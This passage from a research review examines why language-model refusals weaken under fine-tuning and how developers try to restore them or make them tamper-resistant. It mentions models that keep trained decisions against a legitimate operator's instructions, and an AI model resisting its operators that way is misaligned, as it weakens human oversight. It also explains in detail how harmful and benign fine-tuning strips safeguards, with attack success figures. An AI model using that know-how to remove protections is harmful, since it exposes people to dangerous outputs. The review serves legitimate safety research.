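The effect grew with model size (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and with the amount of pre-training (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). It also appeared in the film-review test when the team used preference training for the reversal, and in a model with 72 billion parameters. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit if larger models and models with more pre-training learned faster from any new examples, unsafe ones included. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how quickly the same models learn something that pre-training neither favours nor opposes.

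In a supplementary test, the researchers trained models on unfavourable reviews first and favourable ones second. These models also rebounded, and the larger ones rebounded more. Whatever causes rebound therefore works against undesirable behaviour too. It seems to make any fine-tuned habit easier to reverse, which is closer to the symmetry view than the paper's title suggests.

The paper's abstract says the damage to alignment is disproportionate, "potentially by orders of magnitude". That claim comes from the theorem. Neither experiment measured it, and the largest gap in the resistance experiment was 42%. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the proof assumes a Pareto distribution and that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically across all of pre-training and alignment.

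### What a model returns to

A pre-trained model that answers a harmful request may only be continuing the text in a likely way, so returning to pre-training behaviour is not the same as preferring harm. If the pre-training data had mostly described careful, honest AI systems, elasticity should pull a model towards care and honesty.

Tice and colleagues tested this by varying the text about AI that models were trained on before any post-training. Each of their four main models was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion that included higher-quality material. The first model was trained on the ordinary mixture. For the second, the researchers filtered out most text about AI (though not dangerous knowledge in general). For the third and fourth, they used the ordinary mixture with about 1% synthetic documents added, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems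 behaved badly or well, respectively, in high-stakes situations.

The models then chose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

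| Pre-training text | Matched scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Matched scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The documents about well-behaved AI improved behaviour even in scenarios they didn't cover, and most of the improvement remained after identical post-training on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Pre-training has a lasting effect on behaviour, as the elasticity view holds. But after post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

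Timing mattered more than volume. In other models, the team added the synthetic documents only at the very end of pre-training, using about 500 million tokens instead of 5.5 billion. If influence depended on the quantity of data, these documents should have had less effect, but they had more. Before post-training, late documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices to 1%, compared with 9% when the documents were spread throughout pre-training. Late documents about misaligned AI raised the rate to 73.5%, compared with 51%. After post-training, adding the documents about well-behaved AI late no longer had an advantage, with a rate of 15% compared with 13% when they were spread throughout. Models given late documents about misaligned AI still made misaligned choices 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model.

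### A test with harmless data

Tice and colleagues also tested directly for elasticity by fine-tuning their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' rates generally stayed where post-training had left them, regardless of the pre-training data. If the models were elastic, the rates should have moved back towards their levels before post-training.

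The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI is the clearest test, because its rate could have climbed 24 points, from 27% back to 51%. The rate of the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI could have fallen only four points, so its lack of movement means little. The new training was not trivial in size, since it used almost a fifth as much data as the supervised fine-tuning. That fine-tuning used 4 billion tokens, and pre-training was about 140 times as large.

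The programming data, however, came from the same collection as the post-training data. Even under the corrected version of the theorem, new data that resembles the alignment data shouldn't weaken alignment much. The test also measured choices between two written options, not refusals, and other researchers have found that benign fine-tuning does weaken refusals. Each mixture had only one training run, and the models were small and had no reinforcement learning. The result counts against the claim that any further training returns a model to its pre-trained behavior, but it doesn't settle whether training in the opposite direction does so with unusually little training.

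In a separate test, the team fine-tuned all four models on subtly harmful advice in a single field, such as finance. Every model became broadly misaligned, and no pre-training mixture consistently did better than the others. If pre-training had a strong pull, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI should have taken longer to become misaligned. Developers therefore can't rely on favourable pre-training to protect a model from deliberate harmful fine-tuning.

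### Other evidence for a pull, and other explanations

Some newer work does find that fine-tuning moves models back towards their pre-trained state. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tested which harmless examples most weaken a model's safety training. They ranked 15,000 examples by gradient size, which is roughly how much each would change the weights, and fine-tuned two models on different selections of 3,000. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Qwen-2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 18.4% of harmful requests, compared with 5.8% after training on examples with mid-sized gradients and 2.1% before fine-tuning. Its output was also closer to the pre-trained model's, at a distance of 0.14 compared with 0.18. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

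This is what elasticity predicts, but some of the apparent return may be a change of style, because the high-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers and safety-trained models tend to write at length. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples pushed the weights themselves back towards their pre-trained values. They found modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers, and they call this evidence preliminary.

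*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) explains the same kind of damage without any pull from pre-training. Training on an unrelated task may begin by changing the weights in directions that don't affect safety. But the loss surface is curved, and as training follows the curve, it can start changing the weights in directions that do. Under this explanation, a model loses its refusals as a side effect of the new training and need not end up any closer to its pre-trained state.

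*Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes alignment as "selectively sticky" because models kept to some of their trained decisions even when a legitimate operator instructed them otherwise. Further fine-tuning sometimes increased this resistance instead of reducing it, depending on the subject and the direction of training. The tests involved instructions as well as training, so the results don't contradict elasticity outright, but a uniform pull towards pre-training would not produce such an uneven pattern.

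### Rebound without a pull to pre-training

The most thorough reworking of the theory comes from Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They calculate how a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability of a safe answer, and split the change into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single token, the rebound force is

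−p × A + (1 − p) × B

Here p is the probability of a safe answer, and A and B measure how concentrated the model's safe and unsafe answers are. A is 1 if every safe answer is the same and 0.1 if there are ten equally common ones. A negative result means a push towards unsafe answers.

Suppose a model gives safe answers 95% of the time and has ten equally common unsafe answers. If its refusals are all worded the same way, the force is −0.95 + 0.005, or about −0.95. If it has ten equally common refusals, the force is −0.095 + 0.005, or −0.09, about a tenth as strong. If a model instead gives unsafe answers 95% of the time, with ten equally common answers of each kind, the force is +0.09 and pushes towards safety.

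Pre-training doesn't appear in this formula. The force opposes whatever the model currently does most, and it exists only during training. If the new data looks exactly like the model's own answers, the driving force cancels this opposing force. Elasticity is then a special case in which safety-trained models rebound towards unsafe answers because they mostly give safe ones, often in stock phrases.

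The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Huang, Chen and Dong taught base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained them in one direction and back again. Models trained to be safe quickly lost their safety, and models trained to give bad advice quickly returned to normal when trained on good advice. Both happened however long the first round of training had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues had found a faster decline after a longer first round. Models that had learned a single stock refusal also lost their safety faster than models that had learned varied ones, even when the later data was harmless. The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the results don't confirm the theory's details.

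They also found that the return to baseline was incomplete. They selected models whose safety scores had fallen back to the original level and measured the probability these models assigned to the safe answers from the first round of safety training. In one set of runs with Gemma-2-2B, the typical probability per token was 25% for a model that had never had safety training, 32% after a short first round and 35% after one eight times as long, although all the models now behaved about equally unsafely. A pull towards pre-training can't explain why the remaining effect depends on how long the safety training lasted. This effect also helped when the team repeated the safety training, as models with a longer first round became safe again faster.

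## The view that refusal is a shallow behaviour, quickly lost and quickly restored

Huang, Chen and Dong found that models which had lost their refusals still carried a trace of their safety training. Some researchers think much more survives. On their view, a language model learns to recognise harmful requests during pre-training, when it also acquires its knowledge of dangerous subjects. Safety fine-tuning then mostly adds a connection between recognising harm and declining to help. Later training can break that connection without removing the recognition or the knowledge, and a little safety fine-tuning can restore it.

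If this view is right, one small mechanism controls both refusing and complying, and a little training should be enough to switch a model in either direction.

### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) presented the best-known version of this idea in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. The two chat models they examined began more than 96% of their replies to harmful requests with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

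The researchers then took the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, and started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The base models had evidently learned in pre-training that text opening with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions.

The arithmetic of a reply shows why so small a change can matter so much. The probability that a model gives a harmful reply h to a request x is

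P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the first token and h₂, h₃ and so on are the rest. Suppose a model starts a harmful reply 90% of the time and, once it has started, finishes 90% of the time. It then gives a harmful reply to 81% of requests. Safety training that lowers only the first factor, to 1%, brings the total down to 0.9%. The model now looks safe, but the second factor is still 90%, so any later training that raises the first factor again brings back the full 81%.

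Ordinary training makes it easy for a model to take the shortcut of learning to refuse only at the start of a reply. People who write example replies almost never start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the half-finished harmful replies that a reward model could penalise.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned chat models on harmless tasks, with and without a constraint that kept the first five tokens close to their original probabilities. Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned to summarise conversations, gave harmful replies to 23.4% of harmful requests without the constraint and 3.2% with it, and its summaries were almost equally good in both cases. This supports the idea that much of the damage happens at the start of the reply, though the constraint protects a model only if whoever trains it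 chooses to apply it.

In the same experiment, the damage from benign fine-tuning varied by model and task. Without the constraint, Llama's rate reached 15.4% after training on database queries but only 3.3% after school mathematics. Gemma's stayed below 3% after all three tasks.

How shallow refusal is also depends on how developers train models for safety. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues see the same concentration in early tokens and look for its cause in how safety training unfolds. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that introduces the examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies. Qi and colleagues also deepened Llama's refusals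 by training it to return to a refusal partway through a harmful reply. This model lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but harmful fine-tuning could still break its safeguards.

### The refusal direction

A second line of evidence comes from inside the model. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across such a list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depends largely on one direction. Weakening this direction in a model's activations makes the model answer harmful requests, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list three benefits of yoga.

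Refusal is less uniform than this view suggests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot perform. The cosine similarity between two directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and close to 0 for a few pairs. Weakening the safety direction left many of the other kinds of refusal in place.

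Strengthening any of the 11, however, had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. Only the style of refusal differed, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. So refusal has several internal components, but a single crude intervention can still strengthen them all at once.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The evidence so far shows that refusal is easy to change. The view also needs recognition and knowledge to stay put when refusal changes.

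The best evidence on how post-training affects knowledge comes from comparing models before and after it. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) located stored facts using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, one position at a time, and noted where this shifted the model's answer towards "true". Across seven sets of statements, the resulting maps for Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher. The direction for truthfulness also changed little, but the direction for refusal did change.

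Those facts concerned geography, translation and the sizes of numbers, so the study gives no direct evidence about hazardous knowledge. Activations copied from the post-trained model often didn't work in the earlier one, which indicates that post-training also added some new representations of facts.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a direction for harmfulness that differs from the one for refusal. With each request, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and the model could answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally did not.

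That test is weaker than it looks because "no" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical refusal word. A push towards refusing would therefore produce it whether or not the model's judgement had changed. A reader of an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised a related objection, and the researchers replied that the refusal direction may just bring out refusal words. The paper's more useful finding here is that harmful fine-tuning barely affected the internal signal for harmfulness, even though the models now accepted harmful requests.

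The signal also persists after a model begins to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless replies become easier to tell apart in a model's activations as the reply gets longer. The difference is strong only when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and is much weaker in the ordinary words of the reply. A model can therefore carry a strong signal that a text is harmful without that signal affecting what it writes next.

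### One hundred harmless examples

In September 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues combined these ideas into a single account of why benign fine-tuning removes refusals, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with three levels of safety training: the model as released, a version trained on 256 additional safety examples, and one trained on about 10,000. They fine-tuned every version on 100 or 5,000 harmless instructions, then tested it on the same kind of harmful requests that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used in 2023. GPT-4o mini judged the replies. The table gives averages over two training runs in which all the weights could change. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

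| Model and extra safety examples | Attack success before | After 100 | After 5,000 | General knowledge before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama, about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
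| Qwen, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% |

Most of the damage came with the first 100 examples. A second set of harmless instructions gave similar results, and a Llama model that had learned to refuse through preference training went from 0% to 67.0%.

Some researchers blame such losses on a few unusual harmless examples that push the weights against the safety training. Guo and colleagues therefore tried sets of 100 examples chosen to conflict with that training as little as possible. This usually lowered attack success, but it still reached 53% to 55% with one selection method and 62% to 71% with another, compared with 63% to 83% for random sets.

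The extra safety data helped little. Increasing the number of extra safety examples from 256 to about 10,000 lowered attack success after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from 85.7% to 59.6% for Llama and from 72.4% to 67.5% for Qwen. Models with 256 extra examples did worse than the released models, which had none. This worse result resembles the rebound that Ji and colleagues attribute to elasticity, but the improvement with 10,000 examples does not.

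### How much of the loss was specific to refusal?

Llama lost more general ability than Guo and colleagues suggest when they call the loss mild by comparison. After 100 harmless examples, its general knowledge score fell by 14 to 16 points, or 20% to 25% of the original score. None of these results would pass the nine-tenths utility rule that Hossain and colleagues apply. After 5,000 examples, the Llama models were barely better than guessing. Training this destructive could have removed refusals along with much else, even if refusal was not especially fragile.

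Qwen is better evidence for this view, because its refusal broke down much faster than its general knowledge. After 100 examples, it had lost only 3 to 5 points on general knowledge, but the attack success rate had risen to between 64% and 72%.

The training method also mattered a great deal. Low-rank training leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Many people who customise open models use it because it needs less memory. With this method, attack success after 100 harmless examples was 2.4%, 24.5% and 11.0% for the three Llama versions and no more than 4.5% for Qwen. General knowledge hardly fell. After 5,000 examples, attack success rose to 31–59% for Llama and 9–21% for Qwen. The sudden collapse therefore occurs with only one of the two training methods, though a slower loss of refusal seems to occur with both.

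Results also varied with the test. On another set of harmful requests, training on the 10,000 safety examples raised Llama's share of safe replies from 44.8% to 90.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then lowered it to 47.0%, close to its original level. On the main test, the same harmless fine-tuning left the model far less safe than the one Meta had released.

### Curvature and the last layer

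To find out where refusals break, Guo and colleagues measured Fisher curvature, which describes how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights. Imagine the model at the bottom of a valley, where height represents how far its behaviour has moved from the trained refusals. On a flat valley floor, a small step changes little, but if the sides are steep, the same step takes the model a long way up. For a step of length a in a given direction, the change is roughly

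½ × λ × a²

where λ is the curvature in that direction. If λ becomes ten times as large, the same step does ten times the damage.

The curvature for refusals was concentrated in a few directions. In the Llama model before extra safety training, a single direction per block of weights accounted for about 49% of the measured curvature, compared with 27% for science questions. The extra safety training reduced the curvature for refusals about a hundredfold through most of the network. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased it again in the last layers, by a factor of 11.2 in the final layer, compared with 1.2 for science questions.

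Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route in the last layers that turns recognised harm into a refusal. Their measurements may not fully support this, because they depend on how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to changes in the weights, and this sensitivity shrinks as refusals become near certain. In the simplest case it is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the refusal. Raising p from 50% to 95% cuts (1 − p)² a hundredfold, from 0.25 to 0.0025. Learning to refuse would therefore flatten the valley and forgetting would steepen it, whatever the mechanism. This doesn't explain why only the last layers steepened while the middle ones continued to flatten, so the location of the steepening is the more informative part of the result.

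The researchers then tried to show cause and effect with activation patching. They gave the same harmful request to the safety-trained model and to the version damaged by harmless fine-tuning, copied the activations of one layer from the safe model into the damaged one at the point where the reply begins, and let the damaged model continue. They measured the refusal margin, which is how far the strongest refusal word outscores the strongest word that signals compliance. The effect of a patch is

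(patched margin − damaged margin) / (safe margin − damaged margin)

so 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. If the safe margin were 4 and the damaged margin −6, a patch that brought the margin to −1 would score 0.5. Patching the final layer scored 0.969, which means it restored 96.9% of the margin. The reverse patch, from the damaged model into the safe one, turned the margin negative.

A figure near 100% is almost inevitable for the final layer. A model computes its next word from that layer's activations with only a rescaling and one more multiplication, so copying them copies nearly the whole decision, even if the damage happened much earlier. Better evidence comes from the other layers, where patches had less effect the earlier the layer, and from a test that computed word predictions from each layer as though it were the last. In the damaged model, the signal for refusal words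 still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and went higher. As the view predicts, the refusal signal was still present but was no longer the stronger of the two.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) instead treats the loss of refusal as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones, and adapts general methods for protecting old skills. Guo and colleagues themselves suspect forgetting after 5,000 examples, when refusals and general knowledge both decline. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* derives a law in which the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. This law can hold only at the start of training, because an attack success rate cannot exceed 100%. Guo and colleagues found almost no further rise in that rate between 100 and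 5,000 examples when all the weights could change.

### Ten examples to repair the damage

If benign fine-tuning breaks only a connection, repair should take little training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged models on a few safety examples. Ten were enough to bring attack success back to 0% in models that had been fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough in models fine-tuned on 5,000.

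These numbers are much smaller than the few hundred safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues used to teach refusal to models that had never learned it. The gap suggests that some of the original safety training survived. But Bianchi's models, data and tests were all different, so a firm conclusion would require trying the same ten examples, with the same settings, on a model without earlier safety training.

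The researchers offer a further sign that safety had survived. When they began the damaged models' replies with a refusal phrase, without retraining, attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama model with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with about 10,000. But Qi and colleagues got the same effect from base models with no safety training, which shows that models can learn from pre-training alone to continue a refusal that somebody has started for them.

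Repair restored the refusals but not the lost knowledge. The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples scored 66.5% on general knowledge at the start, 30.6% after training on 5,000 harmless examples and 32.7% after repair. In the two models with about 10,000 safety examples, repair also lowered accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test by 11 to 13 points. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, so it is hard to tell whether ten examples restored the models' earlier judgement or made them refuse too broadly.

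Ten safety examples reversed the effect of 100 harmless ones, but this doesn't establish that refusal is easier to teach than compliance. The safety examples were written to restore refusals, whereas the harmless ones weren't meant to remove them. The researchers also tried no harmless set smaller than 100, and perhaps 20 examples would have done as much damage.

### Transferring refusals from the original model

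*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to repair refusals in a fine-tuned model without further training. The method takes the refusal direction from the original chat model and strengthens it in the fine-tuned model's weights. It changes only the parts of the weights that are most active on harmful requests, so that responses to harmless requests should be little affected.

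They tested five published models that other developers had adapted to medicine, law or finance. For harmful requests in each model's own field, attack success changed as follows.

| Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% |

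The method again helped the Gemma models more than the Llama models against prompts designed to get round refusals. One such attack succeeded 66% of the time on the Gemma finance model before repair and 1% after, but it still succeeded 43% of the time on the repaired Llama law model and 47% on the repaired Llama finance model. False refusals on 1,000 harmless instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. The Gemma finance model, which gained most, also lost five points on a reading test. Chhabra and colleagues had to adjust the strength of the change for each model, so the method isn't quite automatic.

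A direction from the original model still works after fine-tuning, which is good evidence for the view that refusal is shallow. Two of the study's other findings fit that view less well.

Chhabra and colleagues found that the refusal signal in the medical Llama model had lost about a quarter of its strength at the layer they repaired. Almost all of the loss came from earlier layers passing on less of the signal, rather than from changes to that layer's own weights. The activations for harmful and harmless requests had also moved closer together, so the model's recognition of harm had weakened somewhat along with its refusals. Guo and colleagues place the break at the end of the network. The two teams used different models and measures, so both could be right, but there may be no single place where refusals break.

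Before repair, three of the five models never complied with plainly worded harmful questions on general subjects, and a fourth complied 1% of the time. Only the Gemma finance model, at 21%, had lost much of its tendency to refuse. These models had gone through real adaptation to a specialised field and mostly kept their basic refusals. Guo and colleagues made refusal collapse with 100 examples, but that is evidently not the usual result of fine-tuning.

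### Can a different kind of training make refusal less shallow?

If shallowness comes from the training method, a developer might avoid it by choosing a different one. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compared three methods on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and a form of preference training. The table shows attack success on 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised, and the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that each model refused.

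| Training | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Preference | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning, the method that Guo and colleagues used for most of their safety training, did worst in every model on both attack success and refusal of harmless prompts. Preference training had the lowest attack success but still refused about a third of the harmless prompts. The reasoning method gave Gemma by far the best balance between the two. Preference training needed pairs of responses, so it used a different selection of training data, which may explain some of its results.

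The methods also produced different internal mechanisms. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle layers after supervised or preference training, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning. Strengthening refusal left Gemma's general knowledge intact but severely damaged Llama's. The supervised Llama model's score on a short knowledge test fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and then to 0% with further strengthening. In some models, refusal and ability are evidently less separate than the shallow view implies.

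Nguyen and colleagues judged the methods by three criteria. Refusal should not depend on a few components, making a model safer should not reduce its abilities, and developers should be able to correct its safety behaviour with small, targeted edits. None of the methods met all three. Two of the criteria conflict, because a refusal mechanism spread so widely that no small edit can break it will also be hard to correct with a small edit. The case against the reasoning method is also weaker than the headline suggests, because one of its main drawbacks, slower replies, isn't among the criteria.

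The study did not fine-tune the finished models further, so it doesn't show which method's refusals would last longest. Guo and colleagues offer one comparison, for Llama after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Attack success was 67.0% with preference training, between the 59.6% and 85.7% they found with supervised training. Neither study includes that test on a model trained with reasoning.

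## The view that models can be made hard to retrain for harm

Developers did not design most of the safety training described so far to survive further fine-tuning. Some researchers think a developer could build a lasting asymmetry into a model, so that the released weights would be easy to fine-tune for ordinary tasks, such as summarising reports, but hard to fine-tune to answer harmful requests. On this view, it matters little whether control symmetry (a method's tendency to work equally well towards opposite ends) holds for today's models, because a developer could train a model to lack it.

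The researchers who built such models report strong results. Others who tested the same models have mostly found much weaker ones.

### Self-destructing models

An early version of the idea comes from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They call the aim task blocking. A developer trains a model so that adapting it to a particular harmful task costs as much as starting from scratch, while the model stays useful for other tasks. They measure success by the head start that the released model gives an attacker:

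M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

Here Dₙ is a set of n examples of the harmful task, θ is the released weights, θʳ is a set of random weights, f is the best training procedure the attacker can find for each set of weights, and M is performance on the task after training. If 100 examples bring the released model to 85% accuracy and a random one to 60%, the head start is 25 percentage points. The goal of task blocking is a head start of zero or less. With enough examples, even a random model may learn the task, so Henderson and colleagues also define a head start in computing, the amount of computation the released model saves.

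Their training method simulates the misuse. In each round, it trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, then changes the original weights so that the copy would have done worse at that task. It also trains the original on the permitted task so that the model doesn't just forget everything. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will respond to later training. Researchers normally use meta-learning to make models learn faster.

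The small-scale experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify each person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. The researchers replaced all the pronouns with "they" or "their", because with the original pronouns even a model with random starting weights passed 90% accuracy on gender after ten examples. They then tried 50 ways of retraining the blocked model. Whatever the amount of data, it learned to identify gender no better than a model with random starting weights, and it could still identify professions. Removing information about gender without rehearsing the misuse had no effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model. Rehearsing 16 steps of the attacker's training was enough to resist attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps.

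Chat models are harder to protect, because a defence has to stop an attacker from recovering answers that the model has only learned to withhold.

### What a defence would have to achieve

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) define when a defence has succeeded. They call a model immunised if it meets three conditions, and they add an optional fourth.

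The first condition is resistance. The defender sets a limit φ on acceptable harmfulness, and harmful training must not push the model past it. Resistance is strong if the model stays within φ however long the attacker trains, and weak if the attacker can get past φ only by taking more training steps (updates of the weights) than they have the resources to run. The second condition, stability, is that the immunised model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. The third is generalisation. The defender can't know which data an attacker will use, so resistance has to extend to examples the defender never had. These might involve the same harm, such as hate speech, or a different one, such as phishing.

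The optional condition is trainability, which means that an immunised model should learn a harmless task in about as many steps as the original would have needed. A defence can work without it, but a model that resisted all further training would be equally hard to move in either direction, so there would be no asymmetry. Rosati and colleagues leave open whether strong resistance is possible in a model that can still be adapted to other tasks.

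Strong resistance is impossible against an unlimited attacker, because anyone who holds the weights can replace them all with another model's. The practical question is how much weak resistance a developer can achieve, and how much stability the model loses as a result.

### Tampering Attack Resistance

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the rehearsal idea to a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, begins with an ordinary safeguard that doesn't have to be durable. It can be refusal training, or training that scrambles the model's handling of a dangerous subject so that it can no longer answer questions about it. TAR then tries to make the safeguard last by choosing the weights θ that minimise

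λ₁ × average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after simulated harmful fine-tuning, and the average is over several kinds of attack. L_safe is low if the attacked model is still safe, L_keep is low if the unattacked model keeps its abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. The objective is nested because the defender's training includes the simulated attacker's. The attacker trains the model to be harmful, and the defender looks for starting weights from which that training fails.

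In each round, TAR copies the model and trains the copy on harmful data for 64 steps. It then computes a small change to the copy's weights that would make the copy safer, and applies that change to the original. For example, if the harmful training moves a weight from 2.0 to 2.3, TAR computes which way to adjust it at 2.3 and makes the same adjustment at 2.0. This is a shortcut, because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the copy 64 steps later would take too much computing. Finally, TAR trains the original on ordinary text to preserve its abilities.

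The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again, which delayed the attacker only briefly. For dangerous knowledge, they switched to rewarding entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. This eventually held through the whole simulated attack. For refusals, they used the DPO loss.

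The team tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions on three weapons-related subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the fourth column gives the average over 24 to 26 attacks.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Other knowledge, undefended | Other knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
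| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the same attacks, the best method other than TAR let biosecurity accuracy recover to 61.3%. TAR's result was remarkable for its time, though the method removed about a sixth of the model's other knowledge. The average also overstates how well TAR protects a model, since an attacker can try many approaches and keep the one that works best. Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance varied between attacks and depended on which ones TAR had been trained against.

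TAR had a much smaller effect on refusals. After five attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training, and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Most of the evidence for TAR therefore concerns models that have lost knowledge rather than models that refuse to share it.

### Making harmful learning damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin a model's general abilities. An attacker should then end up with a model that is either still safe or no longer useful.

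SEAM works on gradients. A loss has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise it fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Call the gradient on harmful examples g_h and the gradient on ordinary examples g_o. A harmful training step of size η changes the loss on ordinary examples by roughly

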